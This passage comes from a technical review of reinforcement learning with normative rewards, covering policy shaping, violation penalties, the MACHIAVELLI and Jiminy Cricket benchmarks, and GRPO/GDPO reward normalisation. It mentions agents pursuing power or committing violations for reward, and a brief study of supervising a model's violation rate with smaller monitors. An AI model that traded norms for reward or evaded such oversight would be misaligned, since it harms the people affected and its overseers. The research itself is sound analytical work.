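The norm can now affect every choice, including one that earns no task reward. The agent also cannot accumulate points by being polite, because politeness earns none. But the norm's effect on a choice does not carry back to the steps that lead to it. A reward for helping a customer in another room would gradually make walking to that room more attractive, whereas GG-shaped favours helping only once the customer is within reach.

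Earlier versions of policy shaping combined probabilities. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) describes a method with two policies, one learned from the task and one from human feedback. For each action, it multiplies the two probabilities and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, use a weighted average instead:

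P(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_norm(a)

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a designer can change it without training the agent again.

Suppose the clerk can stamp a form, help a customer or insult a customer. Its raw scores for these actions are 2, −1 and −1, and the classifier's differences are 1, 2 and −2. Multiplying them gives 2 for stamping the form, −2 for helping the customer and 2 for insulting the customer.

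| Method | Stamp | Help | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GG-shaped | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% |
| GG-shaped, after adding 3 to every raw action score | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| Product of probabilities | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Average of probabilities (α = 0.5) | 58.7% | 38.3% | 2.9% |

GG-shaped makes the clerk less likely to help and much more likely to insult someone, the opposite of its purpose. Both actions have negative raw scores, so the large positive multiplier for helping lowers that score further, while the negative multiplier for insulting makes that score positive.

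Adding 3 to every raw score does not change the original policy, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But it completely changes the result of GG-shaped, because all the scores are then positive. The result of GG-shaped depends on a constant that has no meaning for the task, while the results of the other two methods do not.

GG-shaped can also make an agent more random. If the classifier's difference is 0.1 for all three actions, it favors none of them, but the raw scores still shrink to 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The clerk then stamps the form only 40.3 percent of the time instead of 90.9 percent. The network might learn larger scores during training to compensate, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. These objections follow from the formula, and Al Nahian and colleagues do not report either effect.

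### More normative actions, by one measure

The researchers trained each type of agent five times per world, for 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World. They compared the three methods with an agent that learned from the task reward alone. Because each method changes the reward or the choice of action differently, they measured behaviour with a ratio:

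normative actions / (normative actions + task actions)

The task actions are those on the shortest path to completing the main task. The normative actions are all other available actions, except those that make the agent fail.

In Playground World, every agent reached the maximum task reward. About 40 percent of the actions taken by GG-pos and GG-shaped were normative, while the agent with only the task reward learned that normative actions were unnecessary.

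This result is unclear because the definition appears to count annoying a teammate as normative, since it is not part of the shortest route and does not make the agent fail. Looking around and waiting would count too. The ratio therefore seems to measure how often the agent does something unnecessary, and an agent that annoyed its teammates would score as well as one that helped them.

The formula for GG-pos does not explain the result either. Helping teammates earns no task reward, so the product is zero, the same as with the task reward alone. The randomly chosen descriptions may have made the rewards noisy, so that the agent was slower to learn that extra actions wasted time. Training an agent on the task reward multiplied by random scores would test this. If that agent also took many optional actions, the classifier's judgement would not be the cause.

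These doubts about Playground World are inferences from the published formulas and definitions. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude instead that agents may take normative actions that do not contribute to their goals, as long as those actions do not reduce the task reward.

### A peaceful superhero

In Superhero World, the agent with only the task reward learned the shorter, violent path. GG-pos and GG-mix followed the normative path almost exclusively, without losing any task reward. GG-shaped chose normative actions more than half the time, but not consistently. The result for this world compares normative actions directly with non-normative ones, so waiting or looking around should not inflate it.

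The success of the two products is consistent with their formulas. The agent earns a sub-reward for learning about the robbery, so if it gets the information by beating the informant, the classifier's score for the beating can reduce that reward. But if γ is 0.9 and the polite route reaches a sub-reward two steps later, its multiplier has to be more than 1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as large as the violent route's to make up for the delay.

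However, the average scores do not fully explain the result. Asking the informant scored better than beating the informant, as it should, but shooting the robbers had a slightly better balance than prompting them to surrender. Other peaceful actions may explain the rest, such as calling the police, which had a normative score of 0.370 and a non-normative score of 0.261.

Changes in wording probably also affected GG-shaped more than the other methods. An agent that learns from a changed reward averages over many descriptions during training. GG-shaped applies the score of the current description directly to the agent's choice, so one oddly worded description can make a good action look bad. The researchers also attribute the method's inconsistent behaviour to descriptions that the classifier misjudged.

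GG-mix was trained with one set of descriptions at a time to test the effect of wording. With two of the three sets, the agent strongly preferred normative actions. With the third, it learned a mixture of normative and non-normative actions, because the classifier had given some descriptions the opposite label. The wording of a description can therefore change the agent's behavior even when the action and its consequences stay the same.

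### A clerk that helps but stamps fewer forms

Clerk World produced the opposite ranking. The agent with only the task reward earned the most and learned not to help anyone. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped anyone either. GG-shaped took two to six times as many normative actions per task action, but earned only about 40 percent of the highest task score.

In the formulas, helping a customer earns no task reward, so the product is zero however high the classifier scores it. This is a simpler explanation than Al Nahian and colleagues' suggestion that the normative reward was too small to make up for the forms lost by helping. Raising the classifier's scores would increase the rewards for stamping forms but still give the clerk nothing for helping. A designer could fix this by adding a small task reward for each customer served, but this would make helping part of the job.

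The researchers conclude that policy shaping handles difficult trade-offs better. This is plausible because it is the only one of their methods that can favour a helpful act without a task reward, but the evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests.

Forms are scattered around the post office, so the clerk has to walk to collect them. The classifier rated walking in any compass direction as more non-normative than normative. If the agent's raw score for walking is positive, GG-shaped makes walking less likely. The clerk then finds fewer forms, and its ratio of normative to task actions rises even if it helps no additional customers. A more random policy would also find fewer forms and raise the ratio.

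According to the paper, the fall in task reward later in training did not come from an increase in normative actions, so some of the lost reward may be unrelated to kindness. The number of customers helped per episode would be a better measure, especially when compared with the number for an agent that ignores norms but chooses its actions just as randomly.

The experiment also does not show that policy shaping is better than a sum. The paper's introduction claims this, but both rewards in the main comparison are products. A sum could reward the clerk for helping, because its normative part does not disappear when the task reward is zero. How much the clerk helped would then depend on the weight of the normative part, as with the three-form robot.

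These criticisms of the Clerk World experiment are again inferences from the formulas and the published scores. GG-shaped may have learned to help more often, but the reported ratio and task score could be much the same if it had not.

### Penalties for breaking a norm

Much of the later work adds an explicit penalty to the task reward. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) do not reward compliance because an agent technically complies with many norms even when they do not apply. If compliance were rewarded, the agent might prolong an episode to collect more rewards. A penalty for each violation removes this incentive.

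In the four-step example, a penalty of 0.5 for the rude act leaves the polite path at 1 point and lowers the rude path to 0.5. The placement of the task rewards does not matter, as with a sum, and the agent gains nothing by repeating the polite act. But a penalty for rudeness would not make the clerk help anyone. The designer would have to make helping an obligation, for example by penalising the clerk whenever a customer leaves without an answer.

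Neufeld and colleagues can express such obligations because they write their norms in a formal logic. A small program tracks whether the agent still has an obligation to fulfil and passes this information to the neural network. They contrast their approach with methods that learn norms implicitly, citing a 2024 paper by Al Nahian and others as an example.

They tested their method on the game Pac-Man. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for winning, and it loses 1 point per step. The simplest norm, which the researchers call "vegan", forbids eating ghosts. The table shows averages over 20 agents trained separately with DQN, the value-learning method from the Ms. Pac-Man comparison.

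| Reward | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| Task reward with a penalty for eating ghosts | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |

The agent with the penalty won more games but scored 621 points less. The 3.71 ghosts in the first row are worth about 742 points, so the lost ghosts more than account for the difference. Unlike in Clerk World, it is fairly clear how much following the norm lowered the score and why.

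Another test, with conflicting norms, was harder. Pac-Man also had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, even though eating ghosts was still a violation. PPO won 81.7 percent of games under these rules, while DQN won 18.1 percent, with an average score of 44. The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers had chosen the penalties for PPO, but it shows that penalties that work with one learning algorithm can severely hurt performance with another.

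They also warn against giving a norm absolute priority. If a self-driving car must avoid collisions above all else, its best policy may be to stay in the garage. They prefer penalties that allow slightly more violations of an important norm when this greatly improves compliance with a less important one.

### Norms that the agent has to discover

The classifier gave the agents in the three text worlds a judgement of every action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, test what happens when an agent enters a community and has to discover the norm for itself. The agent moves through simulated places such as a café and sees when others break the norm, because a red X marks them for one step. Its reward is

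R = R_task − λω

where ω is 1 if the agent has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as a rule about which door to use, so that a language model cannot rely on norms it already knows. As in Superhero World, the shortest path always breaks the norm, but here every violation has a direct cost.

The researchers trained a separate DQN agent for each of 50 norms. With one type of network, the agents completed 10.7 percent of their goals in familiar surroundings, compared with 100 percent when the researchers removed the penalties for breaking norms and for colliding with others. The penalties may have discouraged the agents from moving around before they had learned to reach their goals, much as the agents in the laser maze learned to avoid the beams. Because the researchers removed both penalties together, the comparison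 does not show how much of the difference came from the penalty for breaking norms.

These DQN agents completed the whole task without a violation in 8.0 percent of episodes, all of them under norms about where an agent may go. They never did so under norms about queueing, timing or sharing resources. A norm about forbidden squares depends only on the agent's next position, whereas many of the other norms depend on earlier actions or on other people.

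Language models did better, with Claude Opus 5 completing 55.3 percent of the episodes without a violation and GPT-5.6 Sol completing 44.0 percent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The models learned mostly from penalties for their own actions and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly.

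Training for this skill had only a modest effect. It rewarded a small language model for choosing permitted actions and for judging the actions of others. The model's success rate on new norms rose from zero to 13.7 percent, but it still learned very little from how other agents behaved.

### Norms that help with the task

A normative reward does not always compete with the task. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two agents in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle must coordinate. One agent learns only from the task reward. The other also earns rewards for making outcomes predictable, aligning its values with the other party's, and recognising which of them has the advantage. The agent with the added rewards did about as well as a language model that used the same principles, while the task-only agent did worse.

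In this game, the added terms resemble shaping rewards because they help the agent coordinate, which improves its performance on the task. But in Clerk World, every act of kindness reduces the task reward. Results from one kind of task are therefore weak evidence about the other.

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues consider the more difficult case of an agent that has its own objective and several moral values to respect. They present a theory and algorithms for designing the environment so that the agent learns to act in line with these values while pursuing its objective. Guaranteeing this would address the problem in Superhero World, where discounting can still favour violence if the normative scores are too close together, but it could not correct a classifier that classifies annoying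 one's teammates as acceptable.

### One policy or two, and one score or several

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that most reinforcement learning work on value alignment has an agent maximise a non-moral reward under ethical constraints. One of its examples, by Noothigattu and colleagues, trains two complete policies for Pac-Man. One learns from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the other learns to maximise its score. Unlike GG-shaped, the policy trained on demonstrations can plan ahead, because it learns values for whole courses of action. But it needs demonstrations of the particular task, whereas the classifier trained on comics was meant to work without them.

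Other researchers keep policy shaping but replace the single normative score. For their 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues chose 27 social principles that an action in the comics might follow or violate. They first asked three people to label each comic, but the annotators agreed only moderately, often because the same action fitted several principles. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o to propose labels and asked people to check them.

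Such labels could show why a classifier rates an action highly, for example if it classifies annoying a teammate as friendly. The designer also has to set the relative weights of the principles, because they can conflict. Sagar's *Patronus* uses five moral dimensions (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) to shape an agent's policy in text-based games. A designer can give more weight to fairness than to loyalty, which a single score for normative behaviour does not allow.

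## Text adventure games with moral labels

Al Nahian and colleagues' three text worlds had only twelve locations in total, and the researchers chose the rewards themselves. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. The player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles and making progress. These points work as sub-rewards, but the games' designers chose them to entertain players, not to encourage good conduct.

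### Labels in the source code

A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally relevant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft is a 2 and attempted theft is a 1. An action counts as immoral if some aspect of it is bad, even if other considerations could outweigh that aspect.

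The points sometimes conflict with morality. Human experts wrote a walkthrough for each game that leads to the full score, and 17.2 percent of the rewarded actions in these walkthroughs are labeled immoral. One game gives points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In another scene, the player can help an old man but earns no points for it.

### A penalty on the value of an action

The basic agent, CALM, uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and Q-learning to estimate their values. Hendrycks and colleagues added a second language model that had learned to judge short descriptions of everyday conduct. It reads the word "I" followed by the command and gives a score for how immoral the action is. If the score is above a threshold, the agent subtracts a constant c from the action's value:

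Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c

The researchers set c to 10, which in practice bans most flagged actions. Subtracting c is also policy shaping, but it avoids the problem with GG-shaped, which multiplied the clerk's action scores. If the classifier flags the clerk's insult, the insult's score falls from −1 to −11 and the clerk almost never chooses it. Helping remains as attractive relative to stamping as it was before.

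For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues tried reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each flagged action. They tested both methods with the classifier and with the true labels, starting the agents at five different points in each game and allowing up to 100 actions per episode.

| Agent | Share of remaining points earned | Immorality per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 3.68% | 3.13 |
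| Reward shaping, classifier | 3.68% | 2.15 |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| Reward shaping, true labels | 3.64% | 1.26 |
| Policy shaping, true labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| Human expert | 100% | 14.12 |

Immorality is the total seriousness of the agent's harmful acts towards others. Policy shaping with the classifier reduced it by 39 percent on average and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games, according to the paper's tables. The paper's text instead gives 64 percent and 23 games. About half of the reduction comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. The basic agent had its highest immorality score in *Starcross*, where it made no progress.

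The comparison between policy shaping and reward shaping is not entirely fair, because the penalty was 10 for policy shaping and only 0.5 for reward shaping. A larger deduction from the reward might have closed some of the gap. Policy shaping has the advantage of working from the first action, whereas an agent with reward shaping must commit a bad act before it can learn that the act is penalized. However, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward shaping can take account of an action's consequences. Their classifier's only input is the command, so it cannot determine whether "take lamp" is theft.

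Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an artificial conscience can reduce immoral behaviour without sacrificing performance. But the agents earned less than 4 percent of the available points, so they reached little of the games. The experts, who completed them, had an average immorality score of 14.12. An agent that got further would more often have to choose between points and good conduct, and the conscience might then reduce its score much more.

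The classifier was also fairly weak, with 63.4 percent accuracy on a difficult set of moral questions. When the agent subtracted an amount proportional to the classifier's score instead of using a threshold, its progress fell to 3.08 percent and its immorality was 2.42. With this method, small errors in the score affected every choice.

### Achievements in MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues published a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It contains 134 interactive stories with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks from a list of actions. Each story rewards the player for separate achievements, which need not be good deeds, and the player can collect some without finishing everything in the story. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) notes that an agent that learns to complete such stories and collect achievements pays no attention to the moral significance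 of its actions.

The labels cover violations such as deception, theft and killing, harm to others' wellbeing, and the pursuit of power, including money and social influence. In 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on ten of the games. One used Pan and colleagues' version of the artificial conscience, which lowers the value of flagged actions during training. Another used Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, a weighted average of a task policy and a normative policy. Classifiers supply the normative policy, and α is its weight. In the table, an agent that chooses at random scores 100 for violations and for power.

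| Agent | Share of available points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Game reward only | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Average of policies, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Classifiers alone, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

The agent trained on the game reward earned more than twice as many points as the random agent but committed 62 percent more violations. The conscience removed about nine tenths of these additional violations and lowered the agent's score of 29.7 percent by only 2 percentage points. Averaging the policies with α = 0.5 reduced violations slightly further but nearly halved the agent's score.

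Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method leads to better behaviour than training with a conscience. It did result in fewer total violations, but the conscience achieved most of the same improvement while losing far fewer points. However, averaging lets a designer target one kind of violation without retraining the agent. For example, the agent set to avoid killing with α = 1 scored 50 for killing, compared with 102 for the agent with a conscience.

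Trying to reduce one kind of violation can also increase another. Killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because the alternative to a serious wrong in the stories is often a milder one.

There are few results for recent models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 played MACHIAVELLI games under the supervision of smaller models. In one game, the violation rate was 6.1 percent when the target was 5 percent, and 12.0 percent when the target was 15 percent. The experiment mainly tests the supervision and provides little evidence of how the model would play without it.

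### How large the weight must be

A designer who adds a normative reward to the task reward needs to know how much weight to give it. Let T be a policy's task return, N its normative return and w the weight. The agent prefers a compliant policy c to a violating policy v if

T_c + wN_c > T_v + wN_v

If the compliant policy has the higher normative return, this is the same as

w > (T_v − T_c) / (N_c − N_v)

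The weight must exceed the task return the agent loses by complying, divided by the normative return it gains. This must hold for every violating policy, so the minimum weight depends on the policy with the highest ratio.

Suppose a compliant route returns 8 points and a route with one violation returns 10. If the violation has a normative reward of −1, the weight must be greater than (10 − 8) / 1 = 2. The designer then adds a sub-reward of 3 to speed up learning:

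| Where the agent earns the sub-reward | Compliant route | Violating route | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Violating route only | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Both routes | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| Compliant route only | 11 | 10 | 0 |

Adding a sub-reward to the violating route without adjusting the weight may therefore turn a law-abiding agent into a violating one. A sub-reward on both routes is safe if the agent earns it equally early on each. If it doesn't, discounting gives the sub-reward a different value on each route. With γ = 0.9, a sub-reward of 3 is worth 1.97 after four steps and 1.59 after six, so if the agent earns it after four steps on the violating route and six on the lawful one, the required weight rises by about 0.37.

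Potential-based shaping avoids even this problem. Because it changes the return of both routes by the same amount, the required weight stays the same.

### The civility game

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe a method for calculating the weight. They illustrate it with a small game in which two agents walk to their destinations and one finds garbage in its way. The agent can throw the garbage at the other agent, get past it without hitting anyone, or take it to a bin.

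The agent earns 20 points at its destination and loses 1 on every other step. The normative reward is −10 for hitting the other agent and 10 for using the bin. The table gives the discounted returns of the three policies that are each best for some weight.

| Policy | Task return | Normative return | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
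| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The weights follow from the inequality. Avoiding the other agent loses 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.40 points and adds 10 to the normative return, so it requires a weight above 0.24. Using the bin loses another 1.68 points and adds 2.4 to the normative return, so it requires a weight above 0.7. The method finds the policies that are optimal for some weight, selects those with the highest normative return, and calculates the smallest weight that makes them optimal.

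The weight must be larger for the bin mainly because the agent reaches it late. The published returns match a discount factor of 0.7, which reduces the reward of 10 to 2.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same routes would require a weight of only 0.3. An extra 10 points of task reward on the first step of the uncivil route would instead raise the required weight from 0.7 to about 1.14.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the agent can behave ethically. Any unethical policy scores lower than an ethical one once the weight is high enough, and the environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so a single weight can be high enough for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives a similar result for a single normative reward.

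The proof assumes that a single policy can both minimise violations and maximise praise. If the agent could only reach the bin by hitting someone, no such policy would exist. The method also takes the normative rewards as given, so any mistake in them carries over to the agent's behaviour.

In practice, the algorithm needs an accurate model of the environment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an attempt to apply it to another small world, where an agent crosses a bridge. The calculation already took a lot of computation when every action had a certain outcome. Extending it to uncertain outcomes would require even more, and the formal guarantee would no longer hold.

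The guarantee also applies only to an agent that learns the best policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, which gives a total return of 2.29 for using the bin and 2.27 for ignoring it. Their agent did learn to use the bin, but with such a small difference, an agent in a larger and noisier task could easily learn the second-best policy instead. A somewhat higher weight would make this less likely.

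### Norms without a price

Some people object that certain norms should never be traded off against reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a shopping robot that should never decide to steal. With a weighted sum, the robot refrains only as long as the penalty for stealing outweighs the reward.

The civility game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the destination is worth 200 points instead of 20, but the designer keeps the weight of 0.71. Throwing the garbage at the other agent now returns about 59, compared with about 45 for avoiding it and 33 for using the bin. The agent breaks the norm because reaching the destination is worth more. The designer would need a weight of about 6.1 to make the bin the best choice again.

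With constraints, the designer sets a limit on violations instead of deciding how to weigh them against task reward. The agent then looks for the highest task return among the policies that stay within the limit. If the designer of the civility game forbids hitting the other agent, the best permitted policy has a task return of 2.27, and it remains the best however large the reward for reaching the destination. But this policy ignores the bin, because a ban on harm gives the agent no reason to do good. The designer could also require the agent to use the bin, but that would make a praiseworthy act obligatory.

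Many algorithms enforce a constraint by raising a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is safely below. This is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the algorithm adjusts the weight when the task reward changes. The agent may break the norm many times before the algorithm finds the right penalty. A limit on the average number of violations also permits some of them unless the limit is zero.

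Another option is for the agent to find the policies with the highest normative return and use the task reward only to choose among them. In the civility game, the agent then takes the garbage to the bin, whatever the task reward is. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* describes a version that ranks several values by importance and never puts the agent's own objective first.

A strict order can be too demanding. If helping a customer earns a normative reward every time, the post office clerk should keep helping for as long as it can and stamp forms only when this makes no difference to anyone. A designer who uses several norms also has to rank them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a moral advisor for disagreements between people, called Jiminy. It uses the norms of several stakeholders, such as the family, the manufacturer and the legal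 system in a smart home, to decide what an agent may do. Jiminy first compares their arguments, then combines their norms, and gives one party precedence only if the conflict remains.

### Agents that learn to do nothing

The inequality for the weight compares fully trained policies. An agent that is still learning can only compare what it has experienced, and if the task reward is sparse, it may have experienced only penalties.

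Suppose the two routes worth 8 and 10 points give no points until the end, and the designer chooses a weight of 2.5, above the required 2. An agent that moves at random finishes one episode in a thousand and breaks the norm once per episode on average. A random attempt is worth about 0.01 − 2.5 = −2.49, while standing still is worth 0. The agent therefore learns to stand still, even though the compliant route is worth 8 points.

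Lowering the weight does not solve the problem, because exploring is better than standing still only if the weight is below about 0.01, and the finished agent would then choose the violating route. A sub-reward that both routes share can help at both stages. If random attempts earn 3 points in sub-rewards on average, exploring is worth about 0.51 and the required weight is still 2. The designer could also introduce the penalty gradually, but the agent might learn the violating route first.

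This calculation is a simplified model, not an experiment, but the agents in the laser maze and NormGym behaved similarly when penalties came more often than success. The problem is different if the norm is an obligation, because a clerk that must answer every customer breaks the norm by standing still.

Constraints and priority ordering also have to deal with small risks. Suppose the compliant route is not perfectly safe and leads to a violation in 0.1 percent of episodes:

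| Policy | Task return | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0% |
| Careful route | 8 | 0.1% |
| Fast route | 10 | 100% |

The careful route is optimal under a weighted sum with a weight of 2.5, and also under a constraint that allows violations in up to 1 percent of episodes. If the constraint allows no violations, the agent has to stand still. Giving the norm priority over reward has the same result, as with the self-driving car that stays in the garage. More training would not help in these two cases, because doing nothing is the optimal policy.

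With a sparse reward, even the more lenient constraint can leave the agent idle during training. Until the agent finds the reward, every permitted policy has a task return of zero, and random exploration exceeds the limit. Sub-rewards along the careful route would reward it for moving within the limit. If the norm has strict priority over the task, sub-rewards affect only the choice between policies with exactly the same normative return, and no number of them can make up for a 0.1 percent risk of violating the norm.

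A penalty for each step does not necessarily help either, because it discourages idling only once the agent has learned where to go. In *MoralityGym* (2026), a newer benchmark of moral dilemmas on small grids, the task reward is 100 for reaching a landmark, −100 when an agent comes to harm, and −0.1 for an ordinary step. An agent that stands still for 100 steps loses 10 points, the same as one that wanders for 100 steps without finding the landmark.

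*HAVA* (2025) removes the separate penalty. It checks the agent's actions against written rules and data on accepted behaviour, and keeps a reputation score between 0 and 1. The agent receives the full task reward only if it has been respecting the norms. Unlike the products in the three text worlds, this can discourage a rude act even if the only task reward comes many steps later, because the agent's reputation carries over. Until the agent first finds the task reward, it loses no reward by exploring or by breaking the norms, so it begins to learn the norms only after its first success.

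## Language models trained on a task reward and a second criterion

Choosing the right weight for a norm helps only if the learning algorithm preserves that weight. Group normalisation, which measures each attempt's reward in standard deviations from the group's average, often changes it by enlarging small differences in reward and shrinking large ones. This is mostly useful with a single reward, but when a designer adds two rewards together, a minor bonus can count as much as solving the task.

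Most of these experiments add a reward for a required format, short answers or code that runs without errors, rather than for following a social norm. The arithmetic is the same when the second reward is for following a norm, and a few experiments from 2026 use a safety or social signal.

### Different results with the same advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, starts with a case in which a model makes two attempts at a question, and each attempt can earn 1 point for each of two criteria. If the attempts score 0 and 1 in total, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so their advantages are about −0.71 and 0.71. If they score 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Scores of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. An attempt that meets both criteria therefore gets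 no more reinforcement than an attempt that meets one.

Adding the rewards also hides which criterion an attempt met. A correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer of the right length both score 1. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that the same information is lost when the scores are continuous, such as the accuracy and fluency of an image caption.

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage when extra rewards are independent of correctness. Suppose one of four attempts is correct but meets neither of two extra criteria, while the other three are wrong but meet both. If correctness and each extra criterion earn 1 point, the totals are 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the correct attempt has an advantage of −1.5.

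### A bonus in a group of failures

A more common problem arises when the task reward is sparse. Suppose all four attempts fail, but one receives a bonus of 0.1 for being polite. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The advantages would be the same if that attempt had solved the task for 1 point and the others had received nothing.

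This result comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. The calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which here divides by three, but if it divided by four, the advantages would still match those for a solved task. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect, apart from the influence of a tiny constant that many programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives a similar result for groups in which every attempt gives the same answer. In these groups, the weight of the extra reward almost cancels out, however small the designer made it. It does not generally cancel in groups whose attempts earn different answer rewards, so the problem depends on how often the model succeeds. In groups of four attempts, all four fail 41 percent of the time if each has a 20 percent chance of success, and 96 percent of the time if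 each has a 1 percent chance.

Such groups occur in practice. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes groups of wrong answers in which some earned 0.1 for putting the answer in the right place and others earned nothing. On a set of geometry problems, the format reward reached its maximum much earlier than the reward for correct answers. *EFRame* (2025) warns that a model may learn to prefer wrong answers simply because they are shorter. Dividing by a small standard deviation also makes the updates noisier, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows.

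According to *CoRPO* (2025), a failed attempt should never receive a positive advantage. This seems too strict for sub-rewards. If four kitchen robots all fail but one gets the chicken into the bowl, the designer wants that attempt to receive a positive advantage. Politeness is different because a polite failure may be no closer to solving the task than a rude one.

### Normalising each reward separately

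Liu and colleagues propose a change to GRPO called GDPO, which works in three steps:

1. Apply group normalisation to each reward separately.
2. Multiply the results by the designer's weights and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole training batch, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

In the two-attempt case, an attempt that meets both criteria now has an advantage of 1.41 before the third step if the other attempt meets neither. If it beats the other on only one criterion, its advantage is still 0.71.

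Separate normalisation alone does not solve the problem of the failed group. The task rewards are all zero, so they contribute nothing, and the politeness rewards again give 1.5 and −0.5. The table shows the values before the third step for this group and for another in which one attempt succeeds and a different one is polite. Success earns 1 point and politeness earns 0.1.

| Group | Attempt | Rewards added first | Separate, equal weights | Separate, politeness weighted 0.1 |
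|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | Polite failure | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| All fail | Other failures | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| One succeeds | Success | 1.49 | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| One succeeds | Polite failure | −0.36 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| One succeeds | Other failures | −0.57 | −1.0 | −0.55 |

With equal weights, GDPO makes the second group worse by giving the polite failure the same advantage as the success. This happens because normalising the rewards separately removes the tenfold difference in their size. The designer has to restore this difference with a weight in the second step. That weight also reduces the effect of politeness in the failed group, which a smaller bonus could not do when the rewards were added before normalising.

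The third step can undo this improvement. If no attempt in the batch succeeds and every group looks like the failed one, normalising across the batch enlarges 0.15 and −0.05 to about 1.73 and −0.58. This doesn't happen if other groups include successes, because the third step divides all the advantages by the same number and so keeps their proportions.

GDPO also fails to distinguish some combinations of rewards. Liu and colleagues describe three attempts that each score 1 in total, two by meeting only the first criterion and one by meeting only the second, and state that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But the advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they add up to zero for each attempt.

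### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three kinds of task. In the first, a language model had to call external programs with the right names and settings. The model earned between −3 and 3 points for correctness and 1 point for using the required format. The team trained each model five times on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per question, and averaged the results on a standard benchmark.

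| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Leaving out the division could remedy the problem in the failed group, because a bonus of 0.1 then stays ten times smaller than a reward of 1. In this experiment, however, the model trained without the division never learned the format. Correctness covered a range of six points and format only one, so groups that differed only in format may have produced updates too small to matter. The division enlarges such small differences, which can help a model learn a format even though it makes politeness too important in a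 failed group.

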